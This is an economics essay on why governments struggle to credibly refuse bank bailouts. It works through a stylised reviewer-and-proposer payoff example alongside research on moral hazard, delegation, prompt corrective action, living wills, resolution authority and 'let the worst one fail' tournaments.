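Governments have more occasion to rescue risky banks, so a correlation between expected rescues and risk would be weak evidence that expecting a rescue makes banks take more risk. Dam and Koetter (2012), in *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, isolated the effect of expected rescues by using regional politics in Germany, which helped to explain which banks got support between 1995 and 2006 but, they argue, did not otherwise affect how much risk the banks took.

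A bank's probability of official distress rose from 6.6 percent to 9.4 percent when its expected chance of rescue rose by two standard deviations, roughly the difference between unusually low and unusually high expectations. If regional politics also affected local businesses' ability to repay loans, part of this increase would not be due to moral hazard.

In the 2011 version of their paper, Dam and Koetter also found that supervisors reduced the extra risk-taking by acting directly against a bank's managers and, to a lesser extent, by imposing penalties. Warnings had no such effect, as one would expect if the managers could see that warnings had no consequences.

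In 2001, after a lawsuit, Germany decided to end the state guarantees of its savings banks. In theory, this could have made the banks either more or less careful. Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2010), in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking*, expected creditors who lost a guarantee to start watching the bank, which would make it more careful. But a guarantee also makes a bank more profitable, so without one its owners have less to lose by gambling.

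The savings banks became more careful and stopped lending to their riskiest borrowers. Gropp and colleagues report that the average borrower's Z-score, a measure of financial health, rose by 7.5 percent. The average loan shrank by 17.2 percent. The remaining borrowers paid 46 basis points more interest, even though they were safer.

Gropp and colleagues compared the savings banks with German banks that had never had the guarantee, in case an economic slowdown had made every bank more cautious. They found none of these effects at the other banks. Interest on the savings banks' bonds also rose relative to safer debt right after the announcement, while interest on the other banks' bonds did not. Investors believed this promise, which was easier to believe than a promise to let a giant bank fail, because the guarantee was a legal arrangement that the state could end in a calm year and no single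 savings bank was important enough for its failure to be a national emergency.

The biggest banks probably responded too, although the evidence is less direct. Falasconi estimates that large US banks reduced their borrowing relative to their assets by about 3 percentage points after 2010, and attributes about half of this to lower expectations of a bailout. Duffie argues that the banks grew more slowly once they lost much of their cheap funding. The Financial Stability Board found that the most important banks had become more alike since the early 2000s, but were less alike in countries that had carried out more of the reforms. The difference between countries would fit the theory that banks copy one another in the hope of being rescued together, but the Board does not think it can attribute the overall trend to the reforms.

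### How much credibility the reforms restored

Lenders to the largest US banks seem to have roughly doubled, or slightly more than doubled, their estimate of the chance that the government would refuse a rescue. The latest estimates suggest they still see about an 85 percent chance of a rescue. The reforms probably explain a good part of the change, since Falasconi finds that expectations of a rescue kept falling when Congress passed the Dodd–Frank Act in 2010, but some of the fall came with Lehman's failure, before any reforms.

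The bank failures of 2023 may have changed these beliefs, but it is hard to tell in which direction. Berndt says her findings apply only to the years up to 2022. Falasconi's data include 2023 and 2024, but he mainly compares the years before 2008 with the decade after 2010, and those comparisons cannot show what investors learned from the 2023 failures. Regulators protected Silicon Valley Bank's uninsured depositors but not its bondholders, so the two groups could reasonably have drawn opposite conclusions.

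In the earlier example with invented payoffs, a 15 percent chance of refusal would not have been enough to deter a bad plan. Banks face a more gradual incentive, because their borrowing gets a little more expensive whenever lenders become less sure of a bailout. The banks reduced their debt, which suggests that they responded to the promise even though most lenders expected the government to break it.

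## Ways to bind the decision-maker

In the numerical example, a good plan is worth +10 to the reviewer and a bad plan −20. With a fallback of −30, refusing a bad plan leaves the reviewer 10 points worse off than approving it, and the proposer knows this. The reviewer can make its promise credible by arranging to lose more than 10 points if it approves a bad plan, or by giving up the decision. A more dependent reviewer needs a larger penalty. If its fallback is −80, refusing leaves it 60 points worse off, so the penalty must exceed 60.

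### Reputation

A reviewer that expects many more proposals has something to lose by approving a bad one. Suppose the proposer sends bad plans forever after the reviewer approves one, and good plans forever after the reviewer refuses a bad one. The reviewer's discount factor, δ, measures how much it cares about the future. A point next round is worth δ points now, a point the round after is worth δ × δ, and so on.

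Approving the bad plan gives the reviewer −20 now and −20 in every later round. Refusing gives −30 now and +10 in every later round. Refusing is at least as good when

−30 + 10 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ −20 − 20 × δ/(1 − δ)

This simplifies to 30 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 10, or 30δ ≥ 10 − 10δ, so δ must be at least 1/4. With a fallback of −80, the 10 on the right becomes 60 and δ must be at least 2/3. With a fallback of −300, δ must be at least about 0.9.

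Turnover lowers δ. A chairman who cares only about his own term, and has an even chance of leaving before the next proposal, has a δ of at most 1/2. He would refuse at −30 and approve at −80. This is one reason to give officials long terms, which the economist Rogoff suggests for central bank governors in *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*.

A proposer might not hold one decision against a reviewer forever. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, mostly consider a milder punishment. In their model, a central bank gains when inflation surprises people, but inflation itself does harm. After a surprise, people expect high inflation for one period and then trust the bank again. If the bank has promised zero inflation, its gain from breaking the promise exactly equals its loss in the next period. Because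 the loss comes later, it counts for less, so the bank would break the promise and nobody believes it.

A promise of low inflation can still hold, because the bank gains less by breaking it. The lowest rate that people will believe is

d × (1 − q)/(1 + q)

where d is the inflation rate under discretion and q is the bank's discount factor. If d is 10 percent, a patient bank with a q of 0.9 can credibly promise about 0.5 percent, and one with a q of 0.5 can promise about 3.3 percent. Barro and Gordon expect q to fall during a war, and inflation to rise as a result.

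If the proposer in the example also forgives after one round, approving a bad plan lowers the reviewer's later payoff by only 30δ. With a fallback of −30, that is enough to deter approval if δ is at least 1/3. With a fallback of −80, it is never enough, however patient the reviewer is, because 30δ cannot reach 60. A reviewer's reputation therefore depends heavily on how long proposers remember, and Barro and Gordon admit that they have no satisfactory way to settle that. Rogoff calls reputation fragile for a similar reason, which is that models of this kind usually allow many outcomes, including one in which no reputation ever develops.

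People also need to see what the policymaker did. Stokey compares a central bank that fixes its exchange rate, which anyone can check, with one that controls the growth of money, which people can only infer from later inflation. When bad luck raises inflation in the second case, people stop trusting a bank that kept its word. For the same reason, the power board would do better to promise never to approve a line above a stated temperature than never to approve an "unsafe" plan.

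All of this assumes that the reviewer will still be there for the later rounds. If citywide blackouts would lead the state to abolish the power board, the board would get the −30 from refusing and none of the good plans that were supposed to follow, so its reputation would be worth nothing to it. A finance minister who expects a banking panic to bring down the government is in much the same position.

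### A stricter reviewer

A delegate with different aims can keep a promise that the reviewer would break, even if the decision is made only once. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that a country can sometimes do better by appointing a central banker who puts more weight on stable inflation, relative to employment, than the public does. Workers and firms know the banker's priorities, so they expect less inflation, and this lowers actual inflation.

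Suppose the reviewer hands its decision to a delegate who scores a bad plan at −35 instead of −20 but otherwise scores outcomes as everyone else does. With a fallback of −30, the delegate refuses bad plans because −30 beats −35, so the proposer sends a good plan and the reviewer gets +10. With a fallback of −80, the delegate approves the bad plan, and the reviewer is back at −20.

A delegate who scored bad plans at −100 would refuse at −80 too. But he would also refuse on a day when a storm had left no good plan to send, and everyone else would lose 60 points for no benefit. Rogoff's ideal central banker is much stricter than the public but not infinitely strict, because a very strict one responds badly to shocks. His example is a country that needs to inflate away some of its debt to prepare for a war. *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*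 argues that, at least in the simpler version of its model, giving an ordinary central bank a lower inflation target works better than appointing a stricter banker, because the bank can then respond to shocks as the public would wish.

The main objection to delegation is that whoever appointed the delegate can overrule him. Once workers have agreed their wages, the legislature wants more inflation than its central banker will allow. Rogoff expects it to complain but reappoint him anyway, because his presence keeps next year's inflation expectations low. Critics reply that the government would overrule the central bank the first time they seriously disagreed. Rogoff answers that hearings and debates take time, and that opponents of a reversal can use them to stall. He concedes that this would not work if the legislature were unanimous. A legislature facing a blackout within hours could be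 close to unanimous.

Proposers also have to know that the delegate is strict. They can learn something about this from his career, friends and past statements, and Rogoff thinks that is enough for the device to partly work. Mild strictness doesn't help much, though. The −35 delegate gives in once the fallback falls just five points further, and a proposer that can worsen the fallback may find that easy to do.

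### A price for giving in

A government can also keep the power to overrule its delegate, or to break its own rule, but attach a penalty to using it. If the penalty for an override is 15 points, approving a bad plan leaves the reviewer with −20 − 15 = −35. With a fallback of −30, the reviewer does better by refusing, so the refusal holds and the proposer sends a good plan. With a fallback of −80, the reviewer does better by accepting the penalty and approving the bad plan.

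The arithmetic is the same as for the −35 delegate, but the override can make a very strict delegate flexible in emergencies. If the government loses 15 points by overruling the −100 delegate, he knows it will overrule any refusal that would lose it more than 15. He will probably give way first in those cases to avoid a public defeat. The government then still has a strict decision-maker on ordinary days and may rarely have to use the override.

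Breaking the promise can require a public vote or a written justification, or lead to the loss of a job. Rogoff notes that in many countries the head of the central bank can expect to lose his post if the currency is devalued. The systemic-risk exception in US banking law works partly this way, because officials who invoke it have to sign their names to it. In *Commitment, Rules, and Discretion*, Plosser (2016), who ran the Philadelphia Fed, suggests the milder step of having the Federal Reserve regularly publish what several standard rules imply for interest rates and explain any large departure from them.

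The penalty for breaking a promise is difficult to set. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, argue that the penalty for going back on a strong commitment is a key reason policymakers avoid making one, since they know they may have to suffer it. In the example, a reviewer that gives way at −80 ends up at −35, which is worse than if it had promised nothing.

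Enforcing the penalty is harder still. An Act of 1844 strictly limited how many notes the Bank of England could issue without gold to back them. According to *Rules Versus Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Fischer, 1988), the Bank exceeded the limit in several crises to keep lending, and Parliament typically indemnified it afterwards. Sir Robert Peel, the prime minister behind the Act, had recognised that a crisis might call for discretion. When a breach stops a panic, the people who should punish it are grateful, so the penalty tends to be waived. Proposers who have seen this once or twice will not count on the 15-point penalty.

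Plosser concludes from the history of money that a democracy cannot achieve full commitment. The gold standard and the system of fixed exchange rates that replaced it after the Second World War both eventually broke down. He still thinks laws help, because changing them is slow and difficult. He would also limit a central bank's powers, for instance by restricting which assets it may buy. If officials lack the means to carry out a rescue, preventing one does not depend on their willingness to refuse, at least until the legislature gives them the means.

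### Triggers, and the US rules for weak banks

A trigger, which makes refusal automatic, binds the decision-maker more tightly than a penalty for approving bad plans, because it leads people to submit good plans no matter how bad the consequences of refusal have become. Some AI developers have included triggers in their pledges to pause, but bank supervisors have by far the longest experience with them.

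After the US banking crisis of the 1980s, GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) examined 72 banks that were struggling to meet their capital requirements. Capital is the value of a bank's assets minus its debts, and it absorbs losses before creditors do. In about half of the cases, regulators fixed neither the capital shortfall nor its cause. The regulators had wide discretion and preferred to work informally with banks. GAO judged that they could and should have acted more strongly in 37 cases. Banks were more likely to improve when regulators used their strongest powers, although regulators may have chosen those cases for reasons that also affected the outcome. GAO recommended a "tripwire system" that would tie forceful action to specific unsafe practices.

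The 1991 law that narrowed the FDIC's freedom to rescue banks also created *prompt corrective action*. Its purpose, according to the U.S. Code's *Prompt corrective action*, is to resolve banks' problems "at the least possible long-term loss" to the deposit insurance fund. Supervisors sort banks into five classes by their capital, using several ratios, some of which weight assets by risk. The table shows the simplest ratio, capital as a share of total assets.

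| Class | Capital | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 5% or more | No restrictions |
| Adequately capitalized | 4% to 5% | Limits on taking deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalized | Below 4% | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, normally within 45 days, and its growth is limited |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 3% | Supervisors must also take stronger steps, such as making the bank sell shares or replace its managers |
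| Critically undercapitalized | 2% or less | Supervisors must put the bank into the hands of a receiver or conservator within 90 days |

The supervisor and the FDIC can agree to depart from the last deadline if they document why another course would serve the law's purpose better, but they have to reconsider every 90 days. After roughly a year, they must close a bank that is still critically undercapitalized unless it meets strict conditions. The closure threshold is 2 percent rather than zero so that the supervisor can act while the bank still has something left to cover its debts.

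The rules faced their first severe test after 2007. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) counted more than 300 failures of insured institutions since the crisis began, at an estimated cost of almost $60 billion to the insurance fund. According to American Banker's *GAO Becomes Bank Ally in Claiming Regulators Too Focused on Capital Levels*, GAO found that capital falls only after other signs of trouble appear, and that the triggers had done little to save weak banks or contain the cost of their failure. The Federal Reserve's inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011) concluded that regulators had applied the rules appropriately. It blamed the limits of a system that relies on capital and the suddenness of the economic decline.

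These reviews do not prove the triggers useless, because nobody knows how much the failures would have cost without them. They do suggest that an official can follow a rule faithfully and still act too late. In 1991, GAO asked for tripwires linked to unsafe practices, but Congress tied the compulsory steps to capital, which is easier to define and harder to argue about. Twenty years later, GAO complained that warnings based on capital came too late. Credit Suisse also met its official capital requirements four days before the authorities announced its takeover. Kupiec (2016), in *Fixing prompt corrective action*, proposes a measure that accounts for assets that have stopped paying. He argues that it would give an earlier warning and that depositors could follow it themselves.

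### Why officials delay declaring that a trigger has been met

Someone has to decide whether a trigger's condition has been met. A bank's capital depends on the value of its loans, which depends on a judgment about which borrowers will repay. A bank might report capital of 4.5 percent of its assets. If the supervisor insists on writing down its loans by 3 percent of assets, its capital drops to 1.5 percent and the 90 days begin. They don't begin if the supervisor accepts the bank's more hopeful valuation.

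A supervisor who dreads closing the bank therefore has a reason to be lenient about its loans. He can tell himself that prices may recover, and sometimes they do. But the owners of a nearly insolvent bank have little left to lose, so they may gamble with what remains, and the insurance fund bears much of any further loss.

In the numerical example, suppose the law voids every plan that the reviewer certifies as bad. With a fallback of −30, the reviewer gets −20 by certifying a bad plan as good and −30 by telling the truth, so the law achieves nothing. An independent audit can change that. If the penalty for a false certificate is 40 points and the auditor catches half of them, the expected penalty for lying is 20 points. That is enough when telling the truth is 10 points worse for the reviewer than an unpunished lie, as it is here, but far too little when it is 60 points worse. A trigger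 that the reviewer itself has to declare therefore works only as a penalty for giving in, and has the same weakness when dependence is heavy.

The evidence for such delay is mostly indirect. GAO's 1991 review shows that regulators held back when they had discretion, but habit, optimism or fear of the consequences could each explain why they preferred informal action. After 2007 the inspector general found that regulators had used the triggers properly. Much of the lateness therefore seems to have come from the measure itself, and a supervisor who wants to wait has less need to bend a rule that is already slow.

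### The case against rigid promises

An automatic refusal also applies when refusing is a mistake. Rogoff argues that people drafting a law cannot imagine every kind of shock, or know how to respond to one that has never happened. In 1960, for example, economists knew much less about oil shocks than they did by the 1980s. A vague exception for emergencies invites abuse, and even an exception for wartime requires someone to define war. A long list of precise exceptions makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the government is complying.

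How much harm rigidity does depends on how often no good plan is available. Suppose a storm rules out every good plan in one round out of twenty, and refusing in that round results in −80. In the other nineteen, the proposer chooses between a good plan and a bad one as before. The table shows the reviewer's average result per round.

| Device | Ordinary fallback −30 | Ordinary fallback −80 |
|---|---|---|
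| None | −20 | −20 |
| Delegate who scores bad plans at −35 | +8.5 | −20 |
| Override cost of 15 | +7.75 | −35 |
| Automatic refusal | +5.5 | +5.5 |

The flexible devices do best while the ordinary fallback is tolerable, because they give way only on storm days. Once dependence has lowered the ordinary fallback to −80, they give way every time. The delegate then has no effect, and the override penalty is worse than having no device because the reviewer still incurs it. Automatic refusal still brings good plans on ordinary days, but it leads to disaster one time in twenty. It beats having no device as long as storm days make up less than a third of all days.

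Economists have looked for arrangements between these extremes. In 2006 Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos studied someone who knows he will be tempted to overspend but may also have a real need that nobody else can verify. Under fairly general conditions, the best arrangement is to require a minimum level of saving and let him choose freely above it. No excuse allows him to save less, because he could make up any excuse when tempted. *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe, 2002) studies the same trade-off for a central bank that knows things the public does not. The best arrangement in that case is a legal cap on inflation, which should leave the bank less discretion when the temptation is stronger relative to the value of its private knowledge.

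For the power board, this might mean being able to approve a line up to ten degrees above the normal limit, but no hotter. It would still have to accept blackouts on the rare day when every available plan needed eleven degrees. *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, by Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues, finds in a model that welfare is much lower when a central bank cannot commit than when it simply targets inflation, so a somewhat crude rule can be worth having despite its mistakes.

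The economist Todd Keister's objection applies even without surprises. In his model of banks and depositors, banning bailouts can make a run more likely. Suppose a depositor who withdraws early gets 95 cents per dollar, having lost 5 cents in interest. If she waits while others run, she eventually gets 97 cents with a bailout and 60 without one. If she expects a bailout, she has no reason to join a run. If she knows the law forbids one, she will withdraw as soon as she suspects that others are about to, so a rumour may be enough to start a run.

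Expecting a bailout also leads banks to hold too little cash, which makes runs more likely, so banning bailouts could either raise or lower the risk of a run. Keister finds that a ban does harm even when there is no crisis, because banks then hold more cash than is good for the economy. He prefers to allow bailouts and tax banks' short-term debt, which corrects their incentives without requiring anyone to refuse help in a crisis.

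Keister's argument is strongest for promises about people who can withdraw their money in a run. A ban on rescuing shareholders and long-term bondholders gives depositors little extra reason to panic, provided those investors have enough money in the bank to absorb the losses. For the reviewer in the example, Keister's objection would mean that the fallback is needed more often, whereas the example assumes it is used only when the reviewer refuses.

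Jones (2016), in *The Rise of Bail-Ins and the Quest for Credible Laissez-Faire Banking*, argues that a loud promise of no bailouts may be "an excellent way to create future bailouts." A politician who has ruled out partial help must choose between no help and full help when a crisis comes, and Jones expects any politician to choose full help. In 2008 the US House of Representatives voted down a bailout fund, then approved one a few days later. He therefore suggests, more tentatively, that opposing a medium-sized rescue fund in calm times makes a huge one more likely.

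His evidence is mostly the behaviour of politicians in one crisis, and the harm he describes comes from failing to prepare. A government can announce that it will refuse and also prepare a way to do so, as Denmark did before it imposed losses on creditors in 2011. But preparation has limits. Jones finds it hard to imagine officials turning bonds into shares at three or four trillion-dollar banks within a week, and the Swiss authorities would not risk it even at Credit Suisse alone.

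## Ways to make refusal affordable

Delegates, penalties and triggers are meant to make the reviewer refuse without changing its fallback. The reviewer can instead spend money beforehand on a better fallback. If the fallback's value rises from −30 to −15, refusing a bad plan (−15) is better for the reviewer than approving it (−20), so the reviewer will refuse without having promised anything. The proposer can predict this, so it sends a good plan.

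A better fallback also helps on the storm days in the previous section, when no good plan exists and refusing leads to −80. A reviewer whose ordinary fallback is −15 gets +10 in nineteen rounds out of twenty, and in the twentieth it can approve the bad plan for −20. Its average is +8.5, compared with +5.5 under automatic refusal, so improving the fallback is the better choice if doing so lowers that average by less than 3 points a round.

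The fallback must still be bad for the proposer. If it paid a rejected proposer as much as a good plan would, perhaps as a fee for keeping things running during the changeover, the proposer would lose nothing by sending a bad plan. When a bank fails, the fallback must protect customers and other banks without protecting the owners and managers.

### Limits on debt and size

Chari and Kehoe designed rules for a government that cannot bind itself. In the 2013 version of their model, investors fund firms whose managers choose how hard to work. Nobody else can see a manager's effort, but harder work makes a firm more likely to be healthy. Everyone can see whether a firm is healthy or distressed, but only its manager knows exactly how much it has produced, unless the investors put it through bankruptcy. Bankruptcy reduces output because a replacement manager gets less out of the same firm. The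 best contract is ordinary debt, under which the firm owes a fixed sum and goes bankrupt if it cannot pay. Managers work to avoid bankruptcy, and a government that could bind itself would leave the contracts alone.

Once the managers have done their work, bankruptcy only wastes output. Investors and managers can renegotiate some debts themselves, but the government can go further by taxing healthy firms and using the money to buy up the debts of distressed ones. If the situation arises only once, the government rescues every distressed firm, and managers work less because they expect it. If it recurs, the government has a reason to hold back, because a bailout would reduce managers' future effort, but it still rescues some firms if it doesn't care enough about the future.

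Suppose refusing a bailout would waste $30 billion of output, while granting one would reduce future effort by an amount the government values at $20 billion. The government will intervene. If a legal limit on firms' debt, relative to their value, reduces the waste to $12 billion, it will refuse. The limit also gives managers better incentives, so a bailout would sacrifice more effort. Firms will not limit their debt on their own, since each one's borrowing adds only a little to the government's temptation and all of them bear the consequences. The result is better than having no rules but worse than having a government that could commit to refusing, presumably because the limit reduces debt that helps discipline managers.

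The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 gave US regulators the power to impose losses on a failing financial firm's creditors while its business continues. In the Minneapolis Fed's *A proposal to eliminate the distortions caused by bailouts*, Chari and Kehoe argue that this helps but is not enough. A taxpayer-funded bailout requires higher taxes, which discourage work and saving. Even if healthy firms fund the bailout, each firm borrows too much because it does not connect the help it would get in bad times with the tax it pays in good times. Making creditors bear the losses solves both problems.

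But regulators will cut debts more deeply when the whole sector is in worse trouble, and firms grow too large because they ignore their own contribution to that trouble. The deeper cuts also shift value from creditors to managers and insiders who own shares. This makes the fallback too comfortable for the proposers, who then take less care. Chari and Kehoe conclude that regulators also need to limit debt and tax size, charging each firm for the effect of its growth on everyone else. If regulators set both the limit and the tax correctly, they have no reason to intervene in a crisis.

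Cochrane (2016), in *Chari and Kehoe on bailouts*, points out that Chari and Kehoe reach this conclusion while assuming, for the sake of argument, that the power to impose losses works well. They separately worry that people cannot rely on contracts that officials may rewrite in unspecified circumstances. Setting the right tax is not easy either, because regulators must estimate how much each bank's growth adds to the cost of a future crisis.

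### What regulators built for large banks

Higher capital requirements mean that fewer banks ask for help, and that the hole is smaller when one does fail.

*Loss-absorbing debt* consists of bonds that regulators can cancel or turn into shares once the shareholders' money is gone. In December 2021, the Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2021) reported that the world's most important banks said they had enough of it, apart from four in emerging markets that had until January 2025 to comply.

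The Dodd–Frank power, called the Orderly Liquidation Authority, lets the FDIC use this debt without closing the bank's branches. According to GAO's *Financial Company Bankruptcies*, the FDIC expects to take over only the parent company and move the subsidiaries into a temporary *bridge company*, leaving the old parent's shareholders and bondholders behind to bear the losses. It would restore the subsidiaries' capital from the firm's own resources, make sure they had enough cash, and replace the most senior managers. It would then restructure the group, perhaps selling or closing parts of it.

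Suppose a parent company owes its bondholders $80 billion and has lent the same amount to its main bank, which also has $50 billion of capital. The bank loses $60 billion, which is $10 billion more than its capital. Cancelling $50 billion of the parent's loan brings the bank's capital back up to $40 billion. The shareholders lose their $50 billion. The bondholders now have claims on the remaining $30 billion of the loan and a bank worth $40 billion, so they lose $10 billion. Depositors lose nothing and have less reason to run, although they may still doubt that the losses will stop at $60 billion.

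Using this power requires much the same approvals as the systemic-risk exception. The Treasury Secretary must find that ordinary bankruptcy would seriously harm financial stability and that no private solution exists. According to Money and Banking's *Ending Too Big to Fail*, the government can fund the process temporarily if necessary, but ordinary bankruptcy is meant to come first.

A *living will*, or resolution plan, is a bank's plan for going through ordinary bankruptcy without doing wide damage. Banks file it in advance with the central bank and the FDIC, which can reject it. The proposer (the bank) therefore drafts the fallback that the reviewer (the regulators) would need in order to refuse a bailout. The bank wants the plan approved, but it can borrow more cheaply if its lenders doubt that anyone would dare to use it.

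### Whether the plans would work

In August 2014, regulators told 11 very large banks to rewrite their living wills (Huddleston 2014, *Fed, FDIC tell banks their bankruptcy plans ‘are not credible’*). The plans have probably improved since. In plans filed from 2013 to 2023, GAO found 20 "deficiencies", weaknesses that could make a plan unworkable, and 18 of them were in plans from 2015. The plans also had about 150 less serious "shortcomings", most of them in the early years. Banks generally fixed both kinds of problem on time. After 2015, regulators found no weaknesses in how the plans handled capital. Most problems concerned cash and day-to-day operations.

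Fewer findings could also mean more lenient reviews. GAO reports that the agencies rely largely on professional judgment, and that a weakness counts as a deficiency only if both agencies agree. In June 2024, the FDIC decided that Citigroup's plan was not credible because of how it handled derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. Reviewers found similar weaknesses at four of the eight largest US banks, according to regreport.info's *‘Shortcomings’ — and a ‘deficiency’* (2024). GAO nevertheless counted no deficiency at any of the eight after 2015. In 2026, the Comptroller of the Currency, who sits on the FDIC's board, abstained from the vote to release the agencies' latest feedback, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies publish ‘living will’ feedback* (2026).

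Some of the plans other large banks filed in 2021 made optimistic assumptions about the resources the banks would have in bankruptcy or about getting financial assistance. A plan for managing without a rescue is a weak fallback if it depends on outside help.

The FDIC was not fully ready to do its part either. In 2023 its inspector general found that the agency had not focused consistently on the liquidation power and lacked key elements needed to use it. By March 2025 the FDIC had fully carried out 7 of the inspector general's 17 recommendations, and officials told GAO that planned staff cuts might delay the rest. The bank failures of 2023 did not test the power, because it does not cover insured banks. The FDIC could have used it on Silicon Valley Bank's parent company, but only if the parent's bankruptcy had threatened financial stability.

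Hellwig lists other gaps, including banks that operate in several countries, the supply of cash during a resolution, the valuation of assets, and politics. The FSB adds that banks now rely on outside technology firms and cloud services, which makes it harder to plan for a bank's failure.

According to Investment Executive's report on an earlier GAO review, market participants thought the planning had made large firms easier to wind up, but GAO could not be certain the plans would work because nobody had used one in a real failure. Mercatus Center's *Regulatory Capital*, a comment on a 2013 proposal to raise capital standards, predicted that regulators in a crisis would choose a bailout over "an untested restructuring approach". The Swiss authorities did something close to this when they merged Credit Suisse with UBS.

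Suppose the reviewer has a fallback plan worth −15 if it works and −80 if it fails. With an 80 percent chance of success, the fallback is worth −28 on average, so the reviewer still approves the bad plan. It will refuse only if it is more than about 92 percent sure that the fallback will work. Rehearsals that go well can therefore make refusal credible by raising the reviewer's confidence, even if they don't improve the fallback. The FDIC has begun a programme of such exercises. The Mercatus comment favours capital requirements high enough to make the largest banks sell off businesses until they are less important, which would not depend on anyone's confidence during a crisis.

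### Supporting the best and closing the worst

Even a well-prepared government may be unable to let several large banks fail at once. Philippon and Wang (2021) accept this in *Let the Worst One Fail*, but argue that a crisis determines only how much help the banking system needs in total, and that the government can still choose which banks get it.

Suppose two banks need a total of $40 billion. If the government gives each $20 billion, a bank that spends money on safety mostly just reduces the bailout. In a *tournament*, the government gives $30 billion to the bank that came through the crisis better and $10 billion to the other. The total is the same, so the government has no reason to break the rule. Suppose safer lending costs a bank $3 billion and raises its chance of finishing first from 50 to 70 percent. Because the prizes differ by $20 billion, the higher chance is worth $4 billion,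 so the bank lends more safely. If both banks do, each is back at 50 percent, but a bank that stopped would fall to 30 percent. With more banks, those above the median get more than those below it.

Farhi and Tirole found that it is unwise for a bank to play safe while others gamble, but they considered only rules that treat all banks alike. In a tournament, the one careful bank among gamblers is likely to win. The published version, *Let the Worst One Fail* (2023), finds that the tournament also works when banks take risks because they are too optimistic.

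Competition can do the same for the reviewer in the example, even with a fallback of −300. Suppose two proposers each send a plan and the reviewer can approve only one. If both plans are bad, each proposer has an even chance of gaining 8, or 4 on average. A proposer that switches to a good plan is sure to be approved and gains 5. If the rival's plan is good, a bad plan gains nothing. Both proposers therefore send good plans, and the reviewer never needs to refuse both.

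The most important condition is that the competitors can replace one another. In Philippon and Wang's model, the government can let the worst bank fail because healthy banks can serve its customers or take it over. If mergers are cheap enough, the tournament gives banks ideal incentives. Above a certain merger cost, the government prefers to rescue the worst bank, and the incentives to be careful disappear all at once.

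Philippon and Wang call banks "too-specific-to-fail" when few others can do their work. In their example, only JPMorgan and Bank of New York Mellon specialised in settling tri-party repo, a type of short-term loan. Regulators might require some duplication in such businesses, even if one or two firms could do the work more cheaply, because a threat to let one fail is then credible. When banks are imperfect substitutes, the government can still keep the gap between the prizes if it can resist a small temptation, or if winners would fight to keep the support it promised them. In the second case the bailouts are larger, but in Philippon and Wang's numerical example the extra cost shrinks quickly as banks become easier to replace.

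The government must also be able to control which banks its money helps. If help for one bank spreads to others through the debts between them, the cheapest way to stabilise the system is to put all the money into the most connected bank. That bank then expects a rescue however badly it performs and takes as much risk as it can. Philippon and Wang would therefore restrict how banks use the money, for instance by preventing them from spending it mainly on repaying other banks.

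A tournament also needs enough money for the prizes to differ. If the government can give the worst bank nothing but cannot take anything from it, the gap between the best and worst prizes can be no larger than the whole bailout. A $40 billion bailout can therefore create stronger incentives than a $10 billion one, although economists usually expect banks to be more careless when the government has more money to rescue them. Loss-absorbing debt helps too, because it gives regulators more to take from the losers. But in the model, a government that can borrow cheaply is also more inclined to rescue a weak bank instead of arranging a costly merger.

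Banks might manipulate the measures used to rank them or try to harm their rivals. Philippon and Wang see this as a sign that the incentives are working and would respond by making the prizes more equal. The economist Michaela Pagel, who discussed the paper at a conference, asked in *Let the Worst One Fail* (2022) whether the public would accept such a policy. Giving the most public money to the banks that managed best would be hard to defend publicly. Pagel also noted that individuals inside a bank, rather than the bank as a whole, make its investment decisions.

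Each tournament can also leave fewer contestants for the next one. Switzerland has only one big bank left, UBS, so it cannot reward the better of two in the next crisis.

### How the spare capacity gets cut

Most of these arrangements cost money in years when nothing goes wrong. The power board could keep a team of engineers able to run the grid by hand for, say, $4 million a year. The supplier would then send safe plans, and the engineers would have nothing to do. Dismissing them would save money immediately, while the worse plans would come later. Time inconsistency therefore arises again, because a board that wanted the engineers in the first year to influence the supplier may not want to pay for them once the supplier has done its work.

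The temptation to cut spare capacity is smaller than the temptation to accept a bad plan in a crisis. In the numerical example, suppose that keeping the fallback at −15 lowers the reviewer's payoff from +10 to +8 a round. If the reviewer drops the spare capacity after the proposer has prepared a good plan, it gains 2 points now and gets −20 in every later round. Keeping the capacity is worthwhile if the reviewer's discount factor is at least 1/15, whereas refusing a bad plan with a fallback of −30 to protect its reputation required at least 1/4. But the reviewer has to resist the temptation to cut capacity every year. Officials who expect to leave before the bad plans arrive will see only the saving, and small cuts have no visible effect until the fallback drops below −20.

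After the financial crisis, governments roughly doubled banks' capital requirements, according to Philippon and Wang. US rules have since loosened. Congress eased the Dodd–Frank requirements in 2018. GAO reports that regulators raised the size threshold for filing living wills in 2019, exempting smaller banks, and that the remaining banks now file every two or three years instead of every year, sometimes in a shorter form. In 2023 regulators proposed making more banks issue loss-absorbing debt, but they had not adopted the proposal when GAO reported in July 2025.

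The largest recent change is to the *leverage ratio*, which compares a bank's capital with its total assets and similar exposures without adjusting for risk. The OCC's *Bulletin 2025-41* (2025) reports that in November 2025 regulators cut the requirement for the insured banks inside the largest US groups from 6 percent to at most 4 percent, effective April 2026. For the parent companies, it went from 5 percent to 3 percent plus half of a surcharge for systemic importance. Banking Dive reports that the insured banks' required capital fell by 28 percent on average, while the groups' overall requirement fell by less than 2 percent, or about $13 billion. According to the law firm Chapman, the rule also reduced the amounts of loss-absorbing and long-term debt required.

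Regulators had a serious reason for the change. The ratio ignores risk, so a bank needs as much capital for a US government bond as for a doubtful loan, which can discourage it from trading government bonds. The Federal Reserve (2025) said it wanted the ratio to back up the risk-based rules without discouraging low-risk business. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, had argued that the old standard relied on outdated forecasts of how many safe assets banks would hold, according to *Banking Agencies Ease Capital Requirements*.

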